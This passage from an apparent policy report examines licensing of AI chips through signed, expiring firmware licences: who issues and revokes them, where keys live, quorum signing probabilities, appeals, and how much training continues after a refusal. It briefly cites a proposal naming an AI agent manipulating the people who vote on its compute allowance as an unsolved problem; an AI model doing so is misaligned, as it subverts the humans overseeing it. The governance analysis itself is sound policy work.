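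Bloomberg later found Nvidia Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre with reported links to a former Megaspeed executive, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the machines to a customer in Malaysia, which it did not name. Together, the two accounts are good evidence that the servers crossed a border they were not supposed to cross, but they do not establish who moved them.

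Regular response-time checks might have given an earlier warning. Chips that moved from Malaysia to Shanghai would have replied too slowly to a landmark in Singapore, or stopped replying. But a chip also stops replying if it breaks down, goes into storage or loses its network connection. If 1 per cent of the chips at a 100,000-chip site stopped replying, the issuer would have 1,000 chips to account for, and someone would have to go to the site to look for them.

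Inspection visits can fail too. In a separate case in March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers had used replica servers to deceive inspectors. According to Exame, the prosecutors said about $510 million of equipment had gone to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. If the allegations are true, an annual inspection would have been much too slow, and counting the machines in the racks would not have been enough.

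Inspectors could guard against replicas by making each server they count sign a fresh nonce while they watch. A replica has no genuine chip, so it has no key to sign with. Inspectors could also look for problems that a licensed chip's signature can't reveal, such as broken seals or a second hall of machines missing from the inventory. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers itself after delivery. BIS has far fewer resources than the task requires, according to Transformer, so remote checks would help it most in deciding which sites to visit first.

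## Who should issue the rights, and what is left to the chip vendor?

Someone has to decide whether the evidence from attestation, meters and site visits justifies a licence, but the engineers who design licence schemes mostly don't specify who. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie treats authorisation decisions as out of scope, and mentions only that domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement could make them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists how to issue licences as mainly a policy question. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, covers technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

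Granting a licence involves five jobs, and one organisation need not do them all.

### One application, five jobs

Suppose a company wants to train a model on 50,000 of its own H100s for 90 days. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the run would use:

50,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP a second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

*Setting the criteria* comes before the company applies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives this job to a national regulator or treaty body, which would fix quotas in FLOP. Suppose the rules allow runs of up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips are on an official register and the developer has filed a plan for safety tests.

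*Deciding the application* means comparing one company's case with those rules. The company submits 50,000 device IDs, an address and a description of the project. An official checks them and approves the 90 days.

*Signing* is mechanical. With Petrie's example allowance of 6.8 days, each chip needs 14 licences, so a computer signs 700,000 small files. The computer needs the device IDs but not the safety plan. The chip checks only the signature, which doesn't show whether an official approved anything, so anyone who can operate the signing computer can bypass the decision. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), a proposal for governing AI agents already in use, concludes that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority.

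*Delivering the licence* requires much less trust. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a similar procedure for loading signed rules onto hardware, and points out that the channel doesn't need to be secure because the device detects any alteration. A delivery service could still lose or withhold the licence, so the company should be able to get it from a second source.

The vendor *maintains the firmware* throughout the run. Suppose that in week six it finds a flaw that lets a chip skip the meter, and releases a corrected version. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that each licence state the oldest firmware it works with, so the issuer could require the correction in the next batch. This works only if the issuer has held some licences back. If it signed all 14 per chip at the start, the company could finish the run on the flawed version. And if the corrected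 version crashes, 50,000 chips are unusable until the vendor repairs it or the issuer accepts the old firmware again.

### Should the vendor decide?

CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator renew licences. The vendor is the convenient choice because it already knows which chips exist, runs servers that customers connect to, and signs the firmware.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, argues against letting vendors decide on licence applications because they have a conflict of interest, since refusing a customer would bring bad publicity. Petrie proposes that the regulator decide on applications and sign the licences, then pass them to the vendor to distribute. The vendor could not approve an application by mistake, and the regulator would not have to run much infrastructure.

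The vendor's conflict of interest probably has more to do with lost sales than bad publicity, because strict licensing makes chips less attractive to buy. According to Eastland, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less-advanced chips to the China region in the three months to October 2026. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying effort against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies priority in buying AI chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Transformer contrasts his statement with fraud charges against three men in Singapore and a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China in three months. Nvidia therefore has strong commercial reasons to doubt bad news about its customers, though this doesn't show that it would sign improper licences.

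A vendor could also be too strict. It might delay renewals for customers who buy a competitor's chips, or start charging for renewals. Each vendor would issue rights by its own standards, and Google, which uses chips it designs, would be licensing itself.

### The other candidates

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | Has records of its chips and working servers | Loses sales by refusing |
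| National regulator | Has legal powers, and courts can review its decisions | Foreign custodians have no vote on its rules |
| Cloud provider | Already checks customers and sees their usage | Earns money from approvals and would license its own chips |
| Independent body | Is separate from chip sales and, to a degree, from politics | Needs a legal mandate and income that does not depend on approvals |
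| International agency | Can represent several rival states | Takes long to create, and its members may disagree on criteria |

The US export-control office, BIS, is the closest existing example of a national issuer. In January 2026 it began reviewing exports to China case by case for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), applicants must identify remote users in listed countries and certify that the customer has sufficient security procedures. A third party must test the chip's performance in the United States. But applicants must also certify that the United States has enough of the product and that making it for China won't take factory capacity from American customers.

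Those last conditions have little to do with how anyone uses a chip. If BIS applied similar conditions to the renewal of operating licences, a foreign company that had already paid for its chips could lose the use of them because American buyers wanted more.

The office that decides applications may not control the criteria. BIS said its November 2026 rule on remote access was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

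A national regulator is still the most plausible decision-maker for chips in its own country, mainly because a refused applicant can take it to court. Cloud providers could work under the regulator, dividing an approved site's allowance among their customers. The case for a national regulator is weaker when the chips are abroad. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that an international body would eventually have to agree on a trusted hardware design, oversee production and keep a register. That body could still leave licensing decisions to governments, and a chip might accept a licence from one government or require licences from several.

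### Where is the issuer's key?

A law could make the regulator the issuer and leave the vendor with delivery and maintenance. But the vendor might still be able to take back control of issuing rights, depending on where the chip stores the public key it uses to check the issuer's licences.

In Petrie's 2024 design, the key is part of the vendor-signed firmware, so the vendor can sign another version with a different key or no licence check. The regulator therefore remains the issuer only as long as the vendor cooperates. A government with power over the vendor could also order such a change, even if an international agency was supposed to be the issuer.

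*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests storing the key in memory that nobody can rewrite. This is only a partial solution, because if firmware still performs the check, the vendor can write firmware that ignores the result. The vendor loses this power only when a fixed circuit both holds the key and performs the check, as in the 2025 off-switch design.

The fixed circuit creates the opposite problem, because nobody can replace a stolen key. If the issuer becomes corrupt, or the state behind it collapses, nobody can transfer the chips to a successor unless the old issuer hands over its key.

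| Location of the issuer's public key | Can the vendor get around the issuer? | What happens if the private key is stolen? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor-signed firmware | Yes, with one update | The vendor can install a new key on chips that take the update |
| Fixed memory that firmware reads | Yes, with firmware that skips the check | The vendor can add a new key through firmware |
| Fixed circuit that also makes the check | Not after manufacture | The thief can license those chips permanently |
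| Updatable firmware that several fixed approvers must sign | Only with the other approvers' consent | The approvers can install a new key |

*Embedded Off-Switches* proposes limiting the damage from a stolen key by giving different batches of chips different keys. If the 50,000 chips came from ten equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 5,000 of them. Separate keys don't help if the issuer is discredited, because it would normally hold all ten.

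The last row of the table is a compromise. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which the assembler of each device loads the public keys of several approvers, most likely major states. The device then accepts only firmware that enough of the approvers have signed. *Technical Options* adds that an update could change the list of approvers, so the group could replace a failed member. Small changes to a setting might need fewer signatures than a new version of the whole system. The drawback is that an urgent security fix has to wait until enough approvers have signed it.

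*Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes a simpler hierarchy, in which a carmaker's root key authorises lower keys that sign the firmware for its vehicles. A licence issuer could do the same, keeping its root key offline and signing daily licences with a replaceable working key. But a custodian with a stolen working key could keep signing its own licences by not telling its chips about the replacement. Each working key's authorisation would therefore have to expire by itself, which requires a clock or counter that the custodian can't reset.

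### Checking the vendor's work

The vendor designs the circuit, so even if the key is fixed in it, the vendor could add a second key of its own or a path around the check.

Petrie wants auditors and hired hackers with no ties to the vendor to examine the system, because vendors will want to develop it cheaply and with little disruption to customers. Petrie also suggests that the vendor pay a bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report flaws privately, so that it has a reason to find the flaws first. CNAS proposed that the US cybersecurity agency run such a programme, starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of existing AI chips.

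Published source code lets many more people look for problems. Aarne and Petrie name OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4 as open projects that could supply parts of a trusted design. They expect commercial designs to be weaker because chip companies hurry to market and buyers can rarely judge security. Because the vendor could publish one program and install another, an auditor also has to compile the published code and confirm that the result matches the fingerprint that chips report through attestation.

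Open designs can hide weaknesses too. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two public encryption standards. They propose that rival countries design the sensitive parts together and make each other justify every choice.

Inspectors would also need to check the finished chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one in every thousand. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the chance that the sample included at least one would be:

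1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent

The vendor also normally holds the list that links each chip's identity to its public key, so it could certify a chip that does not exist or deny that a real chip is genuine. *Technical Options* proposes that every party monitoring production publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them.

Governments already have ways to impose duties like these on vendors. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule requires chip factories and packaging companies to get a licence before transferring certain advanced chips, unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Authorized status depends partly on where a designer is headquartered, and Israeli companies cannot qualify. A government could add an independent firmware audit to such conditions. The Chip Security Act is less demanding. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026)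 reports that the version approved in committee would accept vendors' existing business practices as security mechanisms. The Commerce Department could also waive some requirements if they harmed American competitiveness.

### A register of chips and owners

An issuer can't judge the 50,000 device IDs in the application without a record of who is supposed to have those chips. Ansari compares a register that tracks chips from manufacture to destruction with the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of fissile material.

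Besides the licensed chips, Aarne and Petrie would register older AI chips without controls, data centres, chip factories and some manufacturing equipment, all open to random inspection. Owners would send broken devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that they could not falsely report chips as broken after moving them elsewhere. Chips might also log when they were off, and the custodian would have to explain those periods. The buyer and seller would both have to confirm a sale, because otherwise an owner could record a transfer to a buyer who never received anything.

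No such register exists, but parts of one are appearing. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Aarne and Petrie think a census of existing data-centre chips could reach high coverage fairly easily, because a few large companies hold most of them and vendors have sales records. They concede that governments could pressure companies to falsify those records.

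The missing chips matter even if every licence works perfectly. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that new methods let developers combine different kinds of hardware in one training run. If the company in the example added 10,000 unregistered chips of the same speed, its run would grow from 1.6 × 10^26 to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, but the licences would cover only the smaller figure.

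### Slow decisions and fast renewals

The official may need weeks to study an application, but the chips need new licences every few days. An issuer that reviewed the whole application again at each renewal would keep stopping the run. With 50,000 chips idle, the company loses 1.2 million chip-hours a day, or $2.4 million if a chip-hour is worth $2.

Chandra and colleagues propose a slow governance process that decides once per period whether an AI agent may run and how much computing it may use. Someone then signs a licence specifying the model, its budget, the dates and any other conditions. A meter on the accelerator enforces the budget locally, without needing to contact the governing body while the agent is working.

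The slow process is an unusual kind of vote. Verified people spend a special currency to support the agent or to stop it, and a formula gives weight to the number of people as well as the amounts:

strength of a side = (√first contribution + √second contribution + …)²

Five supporters who each spend 4 units have a combined strength of (5 × 2)² = 100. One objector who spends 36 units has a strength of 36, so the supporters win by 64 although they spent only 20 units in total. A larger margin releases more computing power, up to a ceiling that safety evaluators set and voters cannot raise.

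This would be a poor way to license frontier training. Chandra and colleagues restrict it to agents whose effects are mostly reversible and fall on a definable community, such as an agent that allocates power on a local grid. They exclude catastrophic harm, and they regard an agent's ability to manipulate its own voters as the main unsolved problem. But the two-speed structure does not require voting. A regulator could use it for the 90-day run, with the rights renewing automatically each week unless an official stops them.

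Automatic renewal still needs safeguards. Petrie suggests that chips prove they have used their earlier licences before they receive more, so that the company cannot save them up. The issuer would need a second signing site in case the first failed, and a rule for applications it had not answered in time. The November export rule puts the risk of delay on existing operators, whose deadline applies however long BIS takes. Briefly extending a running cluster's old permission would be less wasteful than letting it lapse, unless the issuer had found a specific danger.

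### Appeals, liability and guarding the key

A government that issues licences can single out one company. Petrie and colleagues contrast this with general rules in the firmware, which apply to every user and are harder to use against a particular company. The more discretion an issuer has, the more applicants need written reasons and a way to appeal.

Chandra and colleagues offer a partial model for appeals, in which a finding that an agent caused harm is open to challenge for a set period, with an appeal to a slower and more trusted process. They want a halt to mean a pause and a review, and compare this to the boards that monitor the safety of clinical trials. They don't settle what should happen to a training run during the appeal. Any company could gain weeks by appealing if its licences continued in the meantime, but stopping them would cause delays even for companies that go on to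 win. The issuer could allow enough computing to save the work and serve existing customers, but not to continue training.

Under the proposed liability scheme, the company running an agent posts a bond to compensate anyone the agent harms, and in return its liability is capped as long as it stays within its licence. The scheme offers no compensation to a company whose agent the voters halt by mistake. Applied to chips, this arrangement would make officials too cautious, since they would be blamed for approving a dangerous run while the applicant would bear the loss from a wrongful refusal. Compensation limited to the cost of the idle hardware would reduce that bias without making every refusal a financial risk for the issuer.

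To protect the signing key, *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends certified hardware security modules, which sign messages without revealing the key, and strict control over who can enter the rooms where they are kept. Because a module does not check whether a request is legitimate, a dishonest employee could use it to produce 700,000 extra signatures without stealing the key. The issuer should therefore also compare every signature with an approved application.

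Outsiders would have trouble making the same comparison. Anyone can prove that an issuer signed a licence by producing it, but proving that the issuer did not sign one is much harder. Firmware updates raise the same problem, and *Technical Options* says that such proof for them would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device holding the private key. Without such proof, a government could publicly refuse a foreign company's application and secretly license the same work at home.

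## Who should be able to revoke access, and by what vote?

An issuer revokes a chip's permission by declining to sign its next licence, so whoever can prevent that signature can revoke access. This could be one government, the chip's vendor or a group of states. Alternatively, the chip could enforce a fixed rule, with nobody deciding individual cases.

### A government, a vendor, a group or a rule

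A government can act on evidence that a chip cannot measure. Petrie and colleagues describe licences as a way to respond to a company's conduct away from its chips, such as breaking a regulation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the example of smuggled chips, which would slow down or stop once the authority ended its approval. But the same discretion would let a government stop a political opponent's chips, or a foreign hospital's during a trade dispute. Ansari calls remote disabling a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would not accept, and considers this a bigger obstacle than the engineering.

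In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the vendor would by default hold the power to revoke access. The argument is mainly practical, since hardware companies already restrict their products remotely. Aguirre's examples include Apple, which can lock a device that its owner has lost and reactivate it later. But Apple's lock protects the owner, whereas a chip vendor would be locking out whoever holds the hardware. It could cut off a customer that was suing it or designing a competing chip.

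Requiring several states to agree can make revocation harder to abuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to run a chip, so all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. This protects a company from one hostile government, but it also lets one friendly government keep the company's chips running after every other state has found a serious danger. If the chip needed every state's signature instead, any one of them could stop it, or demand a concession in return for signing.

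An automatic rule, such as a cap on training compute, applies to everyone without an official having to pick a target. It also works on groups that don't fear punishment and states that can resist it. But a chip can apply only rules about things it can measure, and whether a computation is malicious often depends on what someone later does with the results. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a coalition could write a rule that formally applies to the whole world but throttles a type of chip or model that mainly one rival uses.

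### How many signatures should a licence need?

Under a *quorum* rule, a licence is valid only if at least *m* of *n* key holders sign it, so *n* − *m* + 1 refusals block it. If three of five must sign, three refusals block the licence because only two holders are left to sign.

Suppose there are five signatories, and each independently fails to sign 10 per cent of the time. If one signature is enough, access stops only when all five fail:

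0.1⁵ = 0.001 per cent

If all five must sign, access stops unless every one of them succeeds:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

If three must sign, access stops when three, four or five fail. There are ten ways to choose three signatories out of five and five ways to choose four, so the chance is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86 per cent

The same method gives the risk of forgery. To forge a licence, a thief needs as many keys as the licence needs signatures. The last column of the table assumes a 5 per cent chance of stealing each key.

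| Signatures needed, out of five | Refusals that block access | Chance that failures block access | Chance that thieves can forge a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.001% | 23% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 2 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 1 | 41% | 0.00003% |

With weekly licences, requiring all five signers to approve would stop the chips for about 21 weeks a year. Requiring any three of the five would stop them for one week about every two and a quarter years. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends a quorum as a defence against key theft, and setting *m*, the number of signatures required, to a middle value provides most of that defence without frequent stoppages.

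In these figures, every missing signature counts as a fault, but a signatory may refuse because it has found a real danger. Under a three-of-five rule, it would have to persuade two others to refuse before its own refusal had any effect.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research had a failure of this kind in 2025. It had split the key to its election results among three trustees and required all three parts. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* explains that this prevented any two trustees from colluding to learn the outcome or read individual votes. One trustee then lost his part, which left the results permanently encrypted, according to Privacy Guides' *Cybersecurity Company Loses Encryption Key for Internal Election* (2025). Turner reports on the news site Digit that the association is changing to a two-of-three rule and giving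 trustees clearer written procedures.

If each trustee has a 1 per cent chance of losing a key, requiring any two of three keys instead of all three cuts the chance of failure from 3 per cent to 0.03 per cent. However, it also allows two trustees to collude without the third.

Each signatory may also need a quorum of its own staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for two people to approve sensitive operations, and its guidance suggests rotating the duty so that the same people don't have time to conspire. If two officials must both approve a signature, and each is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, their government fails to sign 9.75 per cent of the time, close to the 10 per cent assumed above. Letting any two of three officials approve would cut the failure rate to 0.7 per cent.

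### Why signatories fail together

The calculations assume that each signatory fails for its own reasons, but real governments have allies, suppliers and enemies in common.

Suppose three of the five governments are allies that always vote together and fail to sign 10 per cent of the time. Under a three-of-five rule, the other two votes never matter, and access stops 10 per cent of the time instead of 0.86 per cent. If the allies also keep their keys in the same model of security module, and thieves have a 5 per cent chance of breaking into that model, the chance of a forged licence rises from 0.12 per cent to 5 per cent.

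Shared causes of failure also weaken the one-signature rule. If a faulty software update stops all five signers from signing in 1 per cent of weeks, access fails at about a thousand times the rate in the table.

Even when states have different numbers of votes, one state can still block a decision alone. If a decision needs 67 votes out of 100, a state with 34 can block it. Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to demand enough votes to block decisions, because the others could otherwise combine against it. They mention splitting a state's votes among several independent representatives, but expect governments to make their representatives vote together.

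Adding signatories makes collusion harder but slows decisions. The effect on safety depends on what they are voting on. If every state must approve, the state most willing to take risks decides how strict new restrictions can be, and the most cautious state decides which training runs go ahead.

### Proposals for shared control of training runs

Sastry and colleagues proposed a "start switch" that would give several parties joint control over whether a very large training run begins. The parties could include regulators, independent auditors and an international body, with votes or vetoes. *Artificial intelligence*, a University of Cambridge news release about their report, describes the switch as a measure for particularly risky runs.

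Belfield, one of Sastry's co-authors, compares the arrangement to distributing a veto. He places it in the third phase of a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the fourth phase, the states that control the chip supply would also refuse new chips to any country outside an international system of AI safeguards. That sanction would need no signature check on the chip, but the country could still use the chips it already had.

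Aarne and Petrie go further and consider a mutual veto that would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing. A narrower version would apply only to new kinds of training run or much larger deployments of existing models, but it would be harder to build. They don't expect states to use the veto regularly. It is meant to give countries that have fallen behind enough bargaining power to make the leaders slow down or share their technology.

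This bargaining power is hard to separate from extortion. A state could withhold its signature until a rival improved its safety tests or until the rival lowered a tariff, and the chips would stop in either case. Sastry and colleagues worry that requiring everyone's consent, while it prevents one party from acting recklessly, also gives each party great power over everyone else. They note that vetoes in other fields have blocked progress towards the goals they were meant to serve.

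Nobody has built a prototype, and Ansari lists four questions that proponents of multi-party control have left open: how to choose signatories, what to do when one doesn't answer, how to manage keys, and how much delay approvals would add.

Signatories who don't respond create a problem whether their silence counts as refusal or consent. If it counts as refusal and everyone's signature is required, a state can stop a training run by doing nothing, and an attacker can stop one by cutting a state's communications. If silence counts as consent, the chip still needs a valid signature, so the group would have to create a substitute key for absent members, which thieves would then try to steal.

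Five signatories that lead in AI today may not be the five that matter in ten years, so the group needs a way to admit and remove members and replace their keys. But a majority could use any such procedure to expel a state that kept voting against it.

### The comparison with nuclear locks

Sastry and colleagues modelled the start switch on *permissive action links*, locks on nuclear weapons that open only when several authorised people act together. These locks reduce the risk that one person's mistake or malice leads to the use of a weapon. They also separate custody from authorisation, because the troops guarding a weapon cannot use it on their own.

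The comparison with nuclear weapon locks is poor in other ways. A nuclear weapon stays locked for nearly all of its life, and keeping it locked interrupts nothing, so designers can make the lock refuse whenever there is doubt. A licence system for AI chips that did the same would keep stopping lawful work, and each mistaken refusal would be expensive because a cluster earns back its cost only while it is running.

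The people who unlock a weapon serve one government. They confirm that an order is genuine and carry it out, without voting on whether it is wise. States deciding on a training run would have no common authority above them, and each would be judging a project that might strengthen a rival.

To judge a planned training run, governments would need information that the developer wants to keep secret, such as the model's design and expected abilities. Sastry and colleagues suggest that *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, might eventually help. Such a proof could show that the run met a precise condition, such as a size limit. It could not show whether the resulting model would be dangerous, because the developer may not know that either.

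A start switch also acts only once. If signatories approve a 90-day run and discover a danger in the sixth week, the switch gives them no way to stop the run. For that, they would need licences that expire during the run, and they would have to vote again, or at least have the chance to object, many times before it ends.

### Common rules in place of individual decisions

The designers of flexHEGs, the proposed tamper-resistant enclosures, would limit the people who can revoke access mainly by giving them fewer individual decisions. A *ruleset* in the device's firmware would state what any user may do. The main power would then belong to whoever can change the ruleset.

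Aarne and Petrie describe a basic arrangement with three parts:

1. Every approver, probably a major state or bloc, must sign a new ruleset before any device will accept it.
2. Each ruleset expires after a set time, such as three months, and a device without a current one locks down.
3. If the approvers cannot agree on a replacement, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the existing ruleset.

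The first part prevents one state from imposing rules on the others. Expiry forces users to install new rules and security fixes. The power to extend prevents a single approver from causing every device in the world to lock down by refusing to sign a replacement.

That threat would be especially serious if the state making it had secretly broken the controls on its own chips, since its work would continue while everyone else's stopped. Extensions reduce this danger but don't remove it, because the state could still veto any update that repaired the flaw and so remain the only one free of the rules.

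Deciding how many approvers an extension should need is also hard. With three approvers and a majority rule, two can refuse together to force concessions from the third. If one signature is enough, a state can publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in some of its data centres. Attestation would reveal the old version on any chip that inspectors could reach, but the state could say that the chips it had hidden were lost in transit.

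One alternative is a *ratchet*, under which rules can only become more permissive. Users would then have no reason to fear later restrictions. But the approvers would have to start with strict rules and relax them as they learned which work was safe. If the original rules had a loophole, the approvers could not force users to install a fix.

Hiding a chip's identity can also limit an official's discretion. Petrie and colleagues discuss chips that work only if a trusted landmark server nearby answers them. If the chips' requests are anonymous, the server's owner can't selectively ignore one company's chips. The owner could still ignore all anonymous requests, so the chips would also need to accept answers from other states' servers.

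### A baseline that nobody can take away

A *baseline ruleset* is a set of uses that a chip always allows, even without a current licence. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. The ruleset limits the harm an issuer can do by refusing a licence, because the chip still works for those uses.

They suggest two kinds of protected use. The first is any computation on a group of chips too small to do anything highly dangerous, provided the group's outside connections are too slow for it to join a larger cluster. The second is specific work that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a particular finished model with its safeguards in place or running a common scientific simulation.

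If authorities approved most popular models in this way, chips that serve customers could run permanently without a licence. Only developers who wanted to train new models or run other unapproved work would need one. An issuer could then stop a training project without shutting down a hospital's AI system, as long as the hospital used an approved model.

A baseline has to be right from the start. Chips fall back on it when they have no current licence or ruleset, so the issuer can't enforce a correction by threatening to let either one expire. An owner who benefits from a mistake in the baseline can decline the update. If the issuer had some other way to force a change, the baseline would no longer protect users from the issuer.

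Suppose the baseline allows groups of up to 256 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, such a group performs about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Several years later, researchers find a way to train one model across slow connections. An owner could then link four groups and perform 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. The issuer couldn't prevent this by lowering the limit, because the limit can't be lowered on chips already in use.

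The list of approved work has the same weakness, because approval is irrevocable and people may discover that a model is dangerous long after an authority approved it. If each state could approve work for its own chips, it could also exempt itself from international rules. Aarne and Petrie expect baselines to be very hard to implement in early flexHEGs, so the first chips would probably lack the protection their owners would most want.

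### Commitments that expire, and proof of restraint

Users could also restrict themselves. Petrie and colleagues describe a *binding commitment*, in which a chip's user chooses a ruleset for a fixed period and can't cancel it early. Other parties can check that the commitment is in force, but no outside authority gains the power to stop the chip.

Two rivals could make such commitments in stages. Suppose each has 100,000 chips. One commits 10,000 of them to a limit on training for a year, the other verifies this and does the same, and they continue in turn, so neither ever has over 10,000 more unrestricted chips than the other. If both promise to renew two months before the year ends, a missed renewal gives the other side two months' warning.

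A longer commitment gives the other side more assurance, but it also traps the user for longer if the rules contain a mistake.

When governments issue licences, other states need to know who has received them, and sometimes who has not. If a state says it has lost 5,000 chips, its rivals may suspect that the chips are running in a secret data centre. But if the state could prove that nobody had signed licences for the chips since they disappeared, and the licence check on them was still intact, the rivals would know that the chips could do no more than their baseline allowed.

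Aarne and Petrie suggest a technique for signing firmware updates that might also help here. Each approver would keep its private key inside a flexHEG's guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed. An auditor who saw a counter at 700,000 and only 699,000 published licences would know that 1,000 had not been published. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

The technique conflicts with the advice in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* to keep backups of each signing key. Someone who restored a backup on another machine could sign licences that the original counter never recorded. The backups would therefore have to stay inside processors that enforced the same count, or be locked so that several parties must act together to open them.

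### Grounds, notice and a way back

Limits built into chips can't determine whether a particular revocation is fair, so the issuer also needs legal procedures, starting with a narrow list of grounds. Aarne and Petrie would limit an international scheme to genuine threats to international security and write protections against abuse into national laws or even constitutions. Sastry and colleagues argue that controls imposed before harm occurs are best reserved for harms too large to compensate afterwards. By that standard, an unlicensed frontier training run could justify revocation, but an unpaid bill or a diplomatic quarrel could not.

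Because licences expire, an issuer can give notice without adding anything to the chip. When it signs one weekly licence, it can tell the company that it doesn't intend to sign the next, and why. The company then has a week to save its work and correct any mistake. A week's notice suits a late report or a failed inspection better than a training run that may be producing a dangerous model.

In an emergency, the issuer would need to be able to act first and explain afterwards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that two-person approval can be a hazard when safety requires an immediate response. Licences partly avoid this problem because each one needs two officials' signatures, so either official can block it by not signing. But this also means one dishonest official could stop a lawful project.

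A government can also cut the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that unplugging a whole data centre harms any other important computing in the building. It suggests housing AI chips separately, or unplugging only particular chips or servers and checking the result with cameras. *Keep the Future Human* would let a judge order a halt to AI work that endangers the public. Such an order would add an independent decision before the shutdown, but would also delay it somewhat.

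Signatories could also agree that any one of them may suspend a project for a week, after which the normal quorum would decide. Under a three-of-five rule, this would let one state act quickly on evidence it had not yet shown the others. But the five states could suspend the project in turn, stopping it for five weeks, so they would need to allow only one emergency suspension for each set of facts. The suspension would bind the states by treaty and not by cryptography, since three of them could still sign a licence during it.

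Someone other than the revoker should then review the evidence. Within one country, Sastry and colleagues recommend court review, internal inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and public reports on the regulator's actions. It is less clear where a company could appeal against a group of states. If three foreign governments refused to license its chips, a court in its own country could rule that they were wrong but could not supply the missing signatures.

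Restoring access has the same difficulty. Belfield says that a country excluded from the chip supply need not stay excluded, because the participating states can reassess once it complies. An expired licence leaves the hardware intact, so the chips can resume work as soon as a new licence arrives. But under a three-of-five rule, three states have to sign it. A treaty could set a date by which suspensions must end, but if three states still refused to sign, the chips would stay off.

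## How fast does withdrawal stop a training run, and what does it miss?

When an issuer refuses to renew a licence, the chips keep working until the permission they already hold runs out. On a large cluster, a few days of leftover permission allow a lot of training. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second and that run at 40 per cent of that speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day

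This cluster passes 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about three days. It passes 10^26 in about 29 days.

### From refusal to standstill

| Permission left on the chips | Further training possible | Share of a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.7% |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 5% |
| 35 days (five weekly licences) | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 24% |
| 91 days | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 63% |

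A run the size of Grok 4's would take this cluster 145 days. If the issuer finds a danger in the first month, a week left on the licence makes little difference. But if it finds the danger with five days of training left, just after the chips have received a weekly licence, the developer can finish the model.

The licence is only part of the delay:

time to standstill = time to notice the problem + time to decide + permission left on the chips

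A training run can perform another 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP during a ten-day investigation, more than a full weekly licence allows. Shortening licences from a week to a day therefore achieves little if officials take two weeks to decide, unless they withhold renewals while they investigate.

Stored licences can add much more. Chips in Petrie's firmware design can hold several licences at once, so a custodian who expects a refusal could save them up, for example by asking for 90 days' worth and using only 55. The remaining 35 days, or five weekly licences, would be enough for a second run of more than 10^26 FLOP.

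The issuer could limit such a reserve by requiring proof that a chip has used its old licences, as Petrie suggests. Suppose a chip has received licences 1 to 20 and reports that the highest number it has used is 12. It has at most eight left, and the issuer can refuse to send more until only one or two remain. The custodian gains nothing by using number 20 early, because the chip then rejects all lower numbers.

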